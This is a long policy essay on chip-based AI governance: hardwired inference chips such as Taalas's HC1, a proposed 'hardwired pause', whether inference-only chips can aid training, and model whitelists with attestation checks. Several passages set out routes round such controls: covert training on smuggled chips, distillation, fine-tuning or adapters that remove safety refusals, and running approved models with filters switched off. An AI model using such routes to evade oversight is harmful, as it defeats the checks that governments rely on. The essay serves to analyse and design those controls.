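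The essay proposes halting the production and sale of new accelerators for training clusters through controls on lithography machines and agreements with chipmakers. Existing chips could keep working, which makes the proposal less drastic than Krueger's plan, but they could still train models until they wore out. The author admits that the halt would cost trillions of dollars and disrupt weather modelling, medical imaging and other work that uses the same chips.

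Both essays have a serious objection to hardwired chips, because making them would keep the advanced factories in business. The lithography machines would still run, and the engineers would keep their skills. A government that abandoned the pause could order the designs and memory for flexible accelerators and start making those chips again. If the supply chain had been dismantled instead, rebuilding it would probably take more than a decade. From this point of view, a hardwired pause would eliminate flexible chips but preserve the capacity to make them, which is the more important part of the danger.

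The best reply is that people would put up with a hardwired pause for longer than the alternatives. Under a moratorium, AI services would shrink as old chips failed, and Krueger's plan would end most of those services sooner. Inspectors stationed at working factories would also probably notice preparations to switch back to flexible chips, but whether they would notice in time depends on how long the switch takes.

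The moratorium's author also disagrees with Kokotajlo about safety research and argues that existing hardware is enough for years of work on understanding and controlling models. This claim also supports the case for hardwiring, provided researchers keep some of that hardware.

### Doubts about controlling AI through chips

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes that Plan A is "trustless", meaning safe for each side even if the other tries to cheat. The two governments would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for classifying what chips do. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that, by Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

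One answer is that governments don't need new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Such audits would avoid the problem of missing equipment but make the spying problem worse, because the auditors would have access to a rival's most valuable secrets. Hardwired chips answer part of Friedman's list better. Once they had replaced flexible accelerators, almost nobody would need to classify what a chip was doing. Governments would still have to trust the original chip count and the factory inspectors, and no chip design could keep a government in a treaty it had decided to leave.

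A deeper problem is that researchers might publish a method for training dangerous AI on modest hardware, which tens of thousands of people could then use. Astral Codex Ten, which favours Plan A, concedes that a trustless deal becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train such AI. Defenders of chip control reply that most algorithmic improvements themselves depend on large-scale computing.

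The size of past improvements is disputed. The forum commenter estimates a tenfold gain since 2017, while Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold gain each year, which would have compounded to almost 20,000-fold by 2026. The two figures may measure different things, since the commenter was thinking mainly of new methods, while estimates of the yearly rate can also include better data and many small refinements. At the faster rate, a long pause would need limits on research as well as on chips.

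Smuggling is a related problem. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo holds that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is a reasonable answer under Plan A, where legal projects keep advancing and would still be ahead when the secret one succeeded. It works less well for a pause, because the secret project could catch up, given enough time, if legal AI stopped improving. The problem would be worst if governments had dismantled the legal industry, since a hidden cluster that would be insignificant beside today's data centres could then be one of the most powerful in the world. Hardwired chips would leave other countries with plenty of AI for their defence, but that AI would not be improving.

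Critics have also called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies by comparing them with American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a state database. The paperwork is exasperating, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and the controls have not turned the country into a police state. Alexander argues that chip rules should be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories and their owners are larger companies. Ordinary people don't have an H100 at home, because one costs about $40,000.

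Alexander concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. Regulation of the chip industry would rise from average to heavier than in about 95 per cent of American industries. Governments might temporarily tax consumer hardware, and companies would be forbidden to train new open-weight models after 2030. A less idealistic government might also adopt that ban while ignoring the parts of the plan meant to spread power.

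Alexander contributed some of Plan A's text, so this is not an outsider's verdict. It is persuasive about ordinary citizens, who would seldom encounter the chip rules, but it doesn't cover everything the other plans require. MIRI's draft restricts research and, as MIRI admits, creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", while Krueger says that governments might have to watch former chip engineers in case they secretly start again. A hardwired pause should eventually need less monitoring of data centres than Plan A, but it would give great influence to whoever chose the models built into the chips, and replacing a biased or censored model would require new hardware.

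### The factual disputes

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk would justify giving up better AI. Much of the rest depends on questions of fact:

- Can inspectors tell training from inference on a working GPU if a state has had years to prepare a disguise? Plan A and MIRI's draft need them to. The moratorium's author thinks they can't, and Friedman doubts that either side could rely on the result. A hardwired pause needs it only during the transition.
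- How much can inference-only chips contribute to better models? If the answer is a great deal, hardwired chips lose much of their advantage over an inference quota, and the case for removing AI hardware altogether becomes stronger.
- Does safety research need models more capable than today's? Kokotajlo thinks it probably does, while the moratorium's author thinks researchers have years of work to do without them.
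- How quickly is dangerous training getting cheaper, and do researchers need large clusters to make it cheaper still? Every form of chip control has a time limit, and the answer determines how long it is.
- How many flexible chips could a government hide, and what could it build with them while everyone else stood still?
- How long would factories need to replace the world's flexible accelerators with hardwired chips, and how soon could they switch back?

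## Can an inference-only chip help build better models?

Developers train models on text that people wrote, but they now also use finished models to write training data, attempt problems that the next version will learn from, and do research. All of this is inference, so a chip that cannot train a model might still help someone build a better one. How much it could help depends largely on how much of the model its maker has fixed in place. Taalas's HC1 fixes more of the model in place than any other existing product.

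### How the HC1 works

A GPU keeps a model's weights in memory and fetches them repeatedly as it generates text. The HC1 avoids this by holding Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents depend on the pattern of metal laid down at the factory. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says that a single transistor stores four bits and does the associated multiplication. He calls this a "clever trick" and declines to explain it.

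The forward pass is otherwise the same as on a GPU. Each layer's weights are built into the circuits that multiply them by the incoming numbers, so no weights have to move between memory and processor.

Some of the numbers have to change during use. For every token in a conversation, the model calculates intermediate values that it reuses when it processes later tokens. The HC1 keeps these values, known as the KV cache, in SRAM, a fast writable memory on the same chip. Comparing a new token with earlier ones means multiplying two numbers that were both unknown when the chip was made, so even a hardwired chip needs some ordinary multipliers, although its built-in weights don't use them.

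SRAM takes up a lot of room, which limits how much text the HC1 can process at once. The chip has 53 billion transistors. If each weight used only one transistor and the rest formed standard six-transistor SRAM cells, the chip could hold a little less than a gigabyte of writable data. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 131 kilobytes of cache per token at 16-bit precision, so the chip would run out of space after roughly 7,000 tokens, or 14,000 at 8-bit precision. The true limit must be lower because the other circuits need transistors too. An agent working on a large program may need to process far more text than that at once.

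Rounding the weights to three or six bits also saved room. A three-bit number can take only eight values, compared with more than 65,000 for a 16-bit number. Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the industry had no standard low-precision formats when Taalas began the design, so the company made its own. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on compression and evaluation for Taalas, says the rounding "clearly impacts model quality". Taalas's second-generation design, HC2, uses standard four-bit numbers.

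The SRAM can also hold low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix, W, unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the fixed circuits compute Wx, and the chip adds B(Ax) using A and B from the SRAM. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The owner can replace those numbers at any time.

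Taalas measured its headline speed of 17,000 tokens per second for a single user in its own laboratory, with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Journalists who tried the public demonstration saw slightly lower speeds. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000, and CNX Software's article on the HC1 (2026) gives 15,000 to 16,000, as displayed by the demonstration. For comparison, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 1,936 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on Cerebras's hardware.

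AI Central's *Hardwired* noted in March 2026 that nobody had yet published an independent test of the HC1. The order of magnitude of the chip's speed is still hard to doubt, because anyone can watch the demonstration fill a screen almost instantly. The comparison with other chips is less certain, since the HC1 runs a heavily rounded version of the model. Turing Post adds that tokens per second depend on the length of the text and the number of people using the chip, among other things. Taalas calls the HC1 a "Technology Demonstrator".

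### Why it cannot carry out a training run

The HC1 is built for only the first step of the training cycle, the forward pass. The backward pass needs different operations, which use the weights in a different arrangement and combine them with stored results from every layer. Taalas describes no circuits for this. Other chips could do the backward pass, but the HC1's weights still could not be updated, because they are a pattern in metal. Even if the weights could be rewritten, three-bit values would be too coarse for ordinary training, in which most updates are much smaller than the gap between adjacent values.

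The HC1 also could not do the forward passes of a training run while a GPU did everything else. After the first update, the GPU would hold a slightly different model while the HC1 still ran the old one, so the HC1 could contribute to only one of the run's many thousands of steps.

The adapters are a small exception. Their owner could improve them by trial and error without a backward pass, repeatedly changing some of the numbers at random, running the chip on problems with known answers, and keeping the change if the score goes up. The HC1's speed would make each trial quick, but random search becomes very slow with hundreds of thousands of numbers to adjust. Someone might adapt the model to a narrow task this way, but could not build a new one, because the 8 billion built-in weights would stay the same.

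### Inference chips that can be turned to training

None of these obstacles applies to a programmable inference chip such as Amazon's Inferentia2, which shares its processor core with the training chip Trainium. Its main disadvantage for training is slower networking. According to AWS, the largest Inferentia2 server has 12 chips, 384 gigabytes of accelerator memory and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection to other servers. The Trainium server described in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances for High-Performance Model Training are Now Available* has a connection 16 times as fast.

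A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and some running averages. By this rough estimate, the Inferentia2 server could hold all of this for a model of up to 24 billion parameters, leaving aside the intermediate results. Sending one full set of that model's 16-bit gradients to another server would take at least 3.8 seconds, compared with about a quarter of a second on the faster connection. If the servers had to do this at every training step, they would spend much of their time waiting.

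But training may not require fast networking. Ansari's survey of hardware mechanisms describes training methods in which machines communicate far less often. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training, but they mean that slow networking does not reliably prevent an inference chip from being used for training.

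Rand's work shows that training on Inferentia2 is possible, but not that anybody has trained a leading model on it. The possibility alone means that a treaty can't rely on the "inference-only" label.

### Writing training data

A hardwired chip could most obviously help build a new model by generating training text. At 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 would produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day. A thousand of them would need ten days to match the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. The Weekly Kaitchup puts the chip's cost at three-quarters of a cent per million tokens, so generating that much text would cost about $111,000. The text would fit on a few large hard drives, which anyone could carry to a hidden data centre.

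Most of that text would be of little value, because a model trained on the raw output of Llama 3.1 8B would mainly learn to imitate Llama 3.1 8B. The text becomes more useful if a developer can pick out the best of it. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answers. A model that solves a certain kind of problem on 2 per cent of its attempts has an 87 per cent chance of solving such a problem at least once in 100 independent attempts. The developer can then train a second model on the correct solutions, and that model may learn to solve such problems on its first attempt.

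Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Ansari describes how a developer could use it to get around a limit on training compute. The developer trains a powerful "teacher" above the limit, never releases it, and uses it to produce a smaller "student" below the limit with similar abilities. In a hardwired pause, the teacher would be a model that everybody was allowed to run. Distillation would still work even though the teacher's weights could never change, because the teacher doesn't need to be updated as the student improves.

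A better teacher would cost more, but probably not prohibitively. Taalas simulated a set of hardwired chips running DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and estimated a cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens. At that price, 14.8 trillion tokens would cost about $1.1 million. The estimate is weak evidence because it comes from a simulation by the company that hopes to sell the machine, and nobody has published results from a real one.

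Easily generated data would remove only one of the obstacles to secret training. The student would still need six operations per parameter for every token it trained on, all of them on flexible accelerators. Selecting among the teacher's outputs also can't yield a solution that the teacher never produces. And where no automatic check exists, as in most questions of judgement, the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge.

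### Sampling answers for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes closer to putting inference inside the training run. The model being trained attempts a problem several times, which developers call sampling. A grader, either a program or another model, scores the answers. A weight update then makes the better answers more likely, and the updated model attempts the next problem.

Suppose a developer samples eight answers of equal length from a model with N parameters and trains it only on the best one. Sampling takes 2N operations per token, or 16N for each token position across all eight answers. Training on the best answer takes 6N per token, so sampling accounts for 16N of the 22N operations, or about 73 per cent. If inference-only chips did the sampling, flexible accelerators would do only the remaining 6N, and the same number of them could carry out 3.7 times as many updates.

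The share of operations spent on sampling depends heavily on the training method. If the developer samples k answers for each one used in training, the share is k/(k + 3), or 96 per cent when k is 64. If the model learns from every answer it samples, including the bad ones, k is 1 and the share is 25 per cent. Sampling probably takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because GPUs spend much of their time during sampling waiting for memory.

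Leading developers do not routinely publish how much of their total computing goes to sampling, so no current figure is available for the frontier. If sampling makes up 73 per cent of the operations in reinforcement learning, as in the example, it would account for about 7 per cent of all the operations used to develop a model if reinforcement learning took a tenth of them, and about 36 per cent if it took half.

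A hardwired chip is badly suited to this work because it can sample only from its original model. Its answers are useful for the first few updates, while the learner still closely resembles the original. As the learner changes, they become less useful because they show the original's mistakes and successes rather than the learner's. Developers can correct for small differences by giving more weight to answers that the learner is more likely than the original to give, but this correction soon becomes unmanageable. If the learner is 1.01 times as likely as the original to produce each token in a 1,000-token answer, it is about 21,000 times as likely to produce the whole answer, and a few such answers would outweigh all the others.

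An architecture-fixed chip such as Etched's Sohu does not have this problem. Its owner can copy the learner's new weights to it after every round, so it always samples from the latest version. Even if the chip cannot run a backward pass, it could still do 73 per cent of the operations in the example. A ban on chips that can train would leave these chips in place, and a developer would need only a modest number of flexible accelerators to go with them.

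Adapters put the HC1 somewhere in between. A developer could use flexible accelerators to train an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B without changing the underlying weights. After each round of training, the HC1 could load the latest adapter and sample from the updated model. Training would have to use the same rounded weights as the chip, and the result would still be Llama 3.1 8B with a correction. How much a correction can add is disputed. The Weekly Kaitchup says adapters offer "endless possibilities", but it is written by a contractor for the company.

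A fixed model can also grade answers, since a grader does not have to match the learner. If a hardwired model of the same size read all eight answers in the example, this would add another 16N operations, for a total of 38N. The hardwired chip could do the grading, 42 per cent of the work, throughout the run. The learner may eventually find answers that exploit the grader's fixed weaknesses, so the developer would have to watch for that.

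| Type of chip | Can it sample from a learner as its weights change? | Can it write data and grade answers? | Can it compute weight updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable inference chip (Inferentia2) | Yes | Yes, with any model that fits | Yes, with slower links between servers |
| Architecture-fixed chip (Sohu) | Yes, by loading each new version | Yes, with any model of the right design | Not by design, but a state might find a way |
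| Hardwired chip with adapters (HC1) | Only if the changes are confined to the adapter | Yes, with the built-in model | No, apart from trial and error on the adapter |
| Hardwired chip without adapters | No | Yes, with the built-in model | No |

Whether an inference-only chip can help with reinforcement learning therefore depends on how much is fixed in hardware. A treaty that permitted "inference-only chips" without defining them would allow everything in the table. Commercial systems may also mix hardwired and programmable chips. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would develop systems combining the start-up's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. Such a system would pair a fast sampler with a flexible accelerator, which would be as convenient for training a model as for customers' ordinary use.

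Governments could make architecture-fixed chips safer by limiting their connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the tokens of a conversation but not gradients. They would also slow the delivery of new weights. At 100 kilobits per second, a rate proposed elsewhere for supervised data centres, a copy of DeepSeek-V3 with one byte per parameter would take about 20 months to arrive. An adapter one-hundredth of the size would take six days. But the limit works only if inspectors can also stop people from carrying in new weights on a hard drive, so it brings back some of the supervision that hardwired chips would avoid.

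### Agents that do AI research

Research agents are the hardest route to close, because they need only ordinary inference from a fixed model. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. It could write faster training software, look for methods that need fewer chips, or design experiments for people to run.

Today's HC1 is of little help with such work. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model so small that, as heise online notes, a compressed version runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, though very slowly. But in February 2026 Bajic announced that a leading model was scheduled for HC2 in the winter. If the chip ran a capable model, its speed would help researchers. The Weekly Kaitchup expects that agents' tasks that now take hours would take minutes, and that a model could use the time saved to reason for longer or to try each problem several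 times.

Faster inference helps an agent less when it also has to wait for other things. Suppose an agent spends half its time writing and reasoning and half waiting for experiments to finish. If it wrote and reasoned ten times as fast, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast. In a hardwired pause, the experiments would have to run on the few remaining flexible accelerators, so the waits would probably get longer. Agents could still make progress on questions that need only small experiments or none, which would reduce the number of chips required for a secret training run.

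*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that if a model is capable of restricted research, inspectors must make sure nobody uses it for that purpose. It adds that because inference needs relatively few chips, inspectors could be highly confident of this only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. This is a problem for the hardwired pause, whose chief attraction is that inspectors would not have to monitor chips after they leave the factory. Measuring a chip's electricity use would not help inspectors detect restricted research, since an agent doing that research and a chatbot answering homework questions are both running inference.

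Ansari's two surveys treat this as part of a wider problem. The April survey of hardware mechanisms warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary", as developers improve trained models by adapting them and giving them more computing time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), published in September, goes further and argues that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. It gives the example of a capability that might require 10²⁶ training operations if the model answered in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it could reason for longer or try repeatedly. The figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

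These warnings apply only partly to hardwired chips, because no amount of inference will change weights built into a circuit. But owners can still make the overall system more capable by writing better software for an agent, giving it better tools or letting it think for longer, which a very fast chip can do without a long wait. A pause enforced this way would therefore slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it completely.

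*Beyond Training* also rates 20 ways to govern inference, such as filtering outputs, limiting the rate of requests and restricting what agents may do. The technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. Ansari rates none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and rates 17 inadequate, mostly because they rely on a cooperative company that controls access to the model. A government that had bought a million hardwired chips would not need such a company.

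Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for future ones. On a GPU, an owner with access to the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, and Ansari cites experiments in which fine-tuning disabled safety behaviour. On a hardwired chip, the owner could not change the underlying weights, but adding an adapter might have the same effect. An authority worried about research agents would therefore have reason to approve only chips that had no adapter memory or that accepted only adapters it had signed. Businesses that wanted to customise their models would then lose some of the flexibility that Taalas now advertises.

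## The provisional whitelist: which models may run while flexible chips remain

Few hardwired chips would exist at the start of a hardwired pause. For years, most AI would run on GPUs and similar accelerators, which their owners could use for training again by loading different software. Governments could switch these flexible chips off until replacements arrived, but the public would immediately lose access to most AI, which would remove the plan's main political advantage. The provisional whitelist avoids this by letting flexible accelerators keep operating as long as they run only models on an agreed list.

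The list would restrict dangerous models that already exist, which a ban on training can't do. It would also reduce the reward for secret training, because no monitored data centre could serve an unlisted model and its developer would have to run it on undeclared chips. But a GPU that serves an approved model all day could still train another one at night, so inspectors would also have to look for training. *If Anyone Builds It* says that restricting existing chips to low-capability AIs would be a challenge, though "not an insurmountable one", and that the monitoring would probably require physical access.

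### Drawing up the list

Governments would first have to decide which models qualify. The simplest rule is to allow every model finished by a cut-off date. If governments announced the date in advance, developers would rush to finish models before it, so it would be better to choose a date that had already passed. Developers would then have to prove that a model existed on that date, which is easy for a published model but harder for an unpublished one.

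A capability limit targets the danger more directly. Authorities would test each model, for example on cyberattacks or unsupervised AI research, and exclude those that did too well. But nobody knows how to establish conclusively that a model is safe, as the forum post *What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs* acknowledges. The post proposes that GPUs load only models with a safety certificate. It also cites a precedent for government testing, the White House's evaluation of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models before the company restored public access to them. A treaty would involve many more models. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts between 50 and 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Governments could use a cutoff date to limit the number of candidates and then test the strongest.

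The authority would next register a fingerprint of each approved model's weights. The usual fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length number that software calculates from the entire file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the weights from the hash, so a company could register a model and keep its weights secret, although the testers would still need access to the model.

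Any change to a model's weights changes its hash. Operators often round the weights to save memory, so a popular model might need several entries on the whitelist. Rounding can also change a model's behaviour, as it did on Taalas's HC1, so the authority would have reason to test the rounded versions separately.

Chips or data centres would then have to show which model they were running. One way is attestation, a cryptographic proof that the chip produces. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic process. A security module on the chip creates two matching keys, keeps one private and shares the other. It measures the software on the chip and signs the result with the private key. An inspector can use the shared key to confirm that the signed result came from that chip unaltered.

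Engineers can already do this for a particular model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system whose attestation covers the model's version and the hashes of its files. The inference program starts only after the GPU passes its own security checks. The design in *KNOX* (2026) also links individual answers to the model. It signs a record containing the hash of the weights, the input and the output, so an operator can't quietly substitute another model.

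Inspectors would compare these reports with other evidence. MIRI's draft provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and reruns of declared work. If the available methods can't give enough assurance, chips must be powered off and stay off under supervision. Without that rule, an operator could benefit from being difficult to inspect. The draft's commentary notes that every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States already has two permanent inspectors.

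The last part of the procedure is changing the list. Removing a model could be quick. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* suggests applying expiring licences to inference, so the authority could stop a model by refusing to renew its licence. Adding a model would take longer. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, calls checking whether a model is on a list "an unambiguous and deterministic task" but says that deciding whether to list it requires judgement.

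Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a medium-sized training run in writing. Governments could adapt this rule for adding models to the whitelist. Suspending a model could require the approval of only one side. This would be cautious, but it would also tempt each government to suspend the other's most successful products, so a suspension might lapse after a month unless tests supported it.

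### Modified models and the software around them

Many businesses fine-tune models on their own data, which changes the weights and therefore the hash. A strict whitelist would forbid all of these versions, while a loose one might admit a model trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. The proposal for certified GPUs would accept only original models, but it raises concern about the effect on researchers and hobbyists. As a compromise, it suggests applying the rule only to powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

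MIRI's draft would instead bar developers from using more than 10²³ operations to post-train a model that predates the agreement. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 450 billion tokens under the six-operations rule, or 3 per cent of the original training data. NetoAI's telephone-industry model needed only two billion. The limit would therefore easily allow ordinary customisation, but also the removal of a model's safeguards, which takes relatively little training. A provisional whitelist would need both a limit and a test. Licensed sites could do the fine-tuning, and each new version could have its own entry listing the original model and the data used.

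Low-rank adapters are easier to overlook, because they change a model's behaviour without changing the hash of its main weights. The registered fingerprint would have to cover the main weights and the adapter together. An authority could approve adapters in bulk if they came from a licensed site and passed a standard set of tests, but it couldn't assume that two adapters that are safe separately would be safe together.

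Agent software is harder to list than models, though Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* that it can matter as much to an agent's capability. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes among its goals restricting data centres to listed models and "scaffolds", meaning the software around a model. But listing every version would be hopeless, because programmers revise such software all the time and much of it runs on ordinary computers that a chip treaty would not cover. The authority could more realistically control what happens inside the data centre, such as how fast a model runs for one customer and which tools it can reach from there.

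In August 2025, MIRI's team thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much to help create superintelligence through inference alone. That judgement is harder to defend now. By September 2026, Amodei was citing AI's role in building its own successors as a reason to slow down. For the strongest models, approving the weights without limiting their use would leave open the most important question, which is whether that use could help create superintelligence.

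A list of approved weights also doesn't cover safety filters, the separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. An operator could run an approved model with its filter turned off and still pass the check. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that an attestation also cover the filtering rules, the method for choosing tokens and the software that serves the model, with a signed record of every change. The authority could then freeze the weights but allow quick improvements to the filter. But many filters are small AI models, so a pause would have to let somebody keep training them.

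### Open-weight and small models

An authority can't withdraw an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. MIRI's team accepts that people will keep using such models and tries only to prevent large modifications. Its draft also lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter. Anyone with about half a million dollars of equipment could therefore run a model of that size even if it weren't on the whitelist.

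Leaving an open-weight model off the list could still be useful, because it would keep the model out of large data centres. An owner of 16 chips might run a few agents, while a data centre could run many thousands. But the exclusion would hurt honest businesses most, because they would lose a cheap model that criminals could still use on a small scale. It seems reasonable to list open-weight models that predate the cut-off unless tests show that running them at scale would be dangerous.

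Small research models need an exemption so that students don't have to register the models they train for coursework. MIRI's draft requires no approval for training runs below 10²² operations, which would take 16 H100s about a week. According to its commentary, models trained at this scale have so far seemed innocuous. The draft also allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

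That threshold is hard to apply to a list of models, since an inspector can't tell from a file of weights how many operations went into training it. A limit on the number of parameters would be easier to check, but it would be less closely related to capability, and developers can keep improving small models by training them on the output of larger ones. The authority would need to test the best exempt models regularly and lower the limit if necessary. The tiered licences in Keep the Future Human would suit this arrangement. Weak systems would require only a notification, while the most capable would require strong evidence of safety before development.

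### The strongest models and their owners

The hardest decision is whether to include the best models available when the pause begins. Including them would be risky because they are the most useful for cyberattacks and AI research and may have undiscovered faults, but excluding them would take away tools that people already rely on, which would weaken the argument that a hardwired pause could last. MIRI's team argues that governments should begin the pause before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, since they would otherwise have to control inference too. Each year of delay therefore makes the list more important and harder to enforce.

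Governments could compromise by dividing the list. Models a little behind the best could be available to everyone, and the strongest could run only at closely supervised sites for approved purposes, such as medicine or safety research. The public would notice some loss, but much less than if all the models disappeared. Entries for the strongest models could expire after a year, so keeping one on the list would require a new decision.

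A closed list would protect its members from competition. A company with an approved model could raise prices because no newcomer could train a better one. The advantage would grow once factories built particular models into chips. *AI baked into silicon* predicted in early 2026 that if a company acquired Taalas, its models would become the default in a generation of devices. Governments could require the owners of listed models to license them to other operators at a regulated price, so that companies would compete on service and applications. The developers would surely object to giving up part of their most valuable asset.

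National rivalry would complicate the choice further. If the American models on the list were better than the Chinese ones, the pause would preserve the American lead, and China would have a reason to reject it. Cross-licensing might reduce the imbalance, but only if each country trusted the other's models enough to use them.

### MIRI's list of permitted methods

MIRI's draft also contains a whitelist, but it lists training techniques. Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² operations would have to give the treaty's technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors would confirm that the code used only approved techniques. Older models could keep running under monitoring without individual approval.

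| Case | MIRI's list of methods | A provisional list of models |
|---|---|---|
| Running DeepSeek-V3, which predates the agreement | May run under monitoring | May run if registered |
| Training a medical model with 10²³ operations | May go ahead with approved methods and inspectors' consent | The finished model may not run until the authority adds it |
| Training a 10²³-operation model with a new, more efficient algorithm | Forbidden | No rule about the algorithm |
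| Running a model that somebody trained in secret | The list can't identify the model | Forbidden, because the model has no entry |

The list of methods is meant to prevent algorithmic progress, which a list of models doesn't do. But a list of models is easier to apply. Inspectors can compare two hashes without understanding how a model works, while it may take an expert to tell whether a modified training technique is new. The two lists would work well together, since if a hardwired pause allowed new models onto its list, it could require their developers to have used only approved methods.

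### How ready the checks are

Attestation is much closer to being good enough for a company's customers than for a rival government. Ansari's hardware survey of April 2026 rates attestation on AI chips as needing more research before governments can rely on it. *Beyond Training*, published five months later, rates attested inference as two to three years away. The ratings differ partly because *Beyond Training* considers whether suppliers could adapt existing products. Google, for instance, already sells secure computing of this kind, but none of the four providers surveyed (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offers it through its ordinary model service. Ansari considers attestation only partly adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

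Scale is one obstacle. The April survey, relying on earlier work, reports that secure computing did not yet work across multiple GPUs, although Nvidia had indicated that it would add this. DeepSeek-V3 needs at least nine H100s just to hold its weights at one byte each, so single-chip attestation would miss many of the most important models. O'Gara and colleagues list secure operation across many GPUs among their open research questions. In November 2026, *From Models to Services* still described confirming a closed model's identity at production scale and low cost as an open problem.

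Someone might tamper with the chip or exploit a flaw in its security module, a supplier might be dishonest, or the operator might do work that the measurements don't cover. Suppliers are a particular problem for rival states, since neither wants to trust a security module that the other could have influenced. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

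The draft therefore has each side use its own devices, outside the accelerator, to check a random sample of recorded work. If a share p of the answers came from unlisted models, the chance that n random checks would miss all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean checks would show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the answers broke the rules.

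This makes even slow checks practical. A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, but it takes about 803 seconds of GPU time for a 13-billion-parameter model. In the draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs sets aside 100 to make these proofs, and they complete about 11,000 a day. A day without a failure rules out a violation rate above 0.028 per cent. Since the fleet handles 17 billion requests a day, almost five million of them could still break the rules. That is the work of about 56 GPUs, too few to matter much for most purposes. The calculation assumes that every check detects any violation present, and it covers only the work that the equipment recorded.

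A failed check might mean cheating, but a hardware fault or a software error could also cause one. Even an honest rerun may differ slightly from the original, because the number of requests a chip processes together can affect how it rounds its calculations. The draft would have operators record that number. It would also have governments agree beforehand on a procedure for revealing more information in stages until they can tell an error from a violation.

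Estimates of when these checks could be ready vary. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the things governments could verify now or soon. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* first called rapid upgrades to existing data centres an open question, then added that they were probably feasible and that prototypes might appear within months. MIRI's team expects sufficiently secure on-chip mechanisms to need another two to five years of development. Governments starting today would have to rely mainly on physical inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable now, and keep some data centres switched off until better checks were available.

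### When the list becomes silicon

Approving a model for GPUs is reversible. If someone finds a flaw, the developer can retrain the model, register the new hash and replace the file. On a hardwired chip, the faulty weights remain for as long as the chip works.

Suppose factories have shipped a million chips with the same approved model, 800,000 to data centres and 200,000 inside products such as medical devices and factory machines. A year later, somebody publishes a phrase that reliably makes the model help with cyberattacks.

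Data-centre operators could respond first with an outside filter that blocks the phrase and its likely variations. This could take only hours and wouldn't require changing the model. Clever users would look for new wordings, so the filter would need updates and would probably have to read the model's answers too. It would also need its own chips. If each hardwired chip produced 17,000 tokens per second, like the HC1, and the filter had 80 million parameters, checking all the output of 800,000 busy chips would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the speed MIRI's draft assumes for training, that would require about 2,200 H100s.

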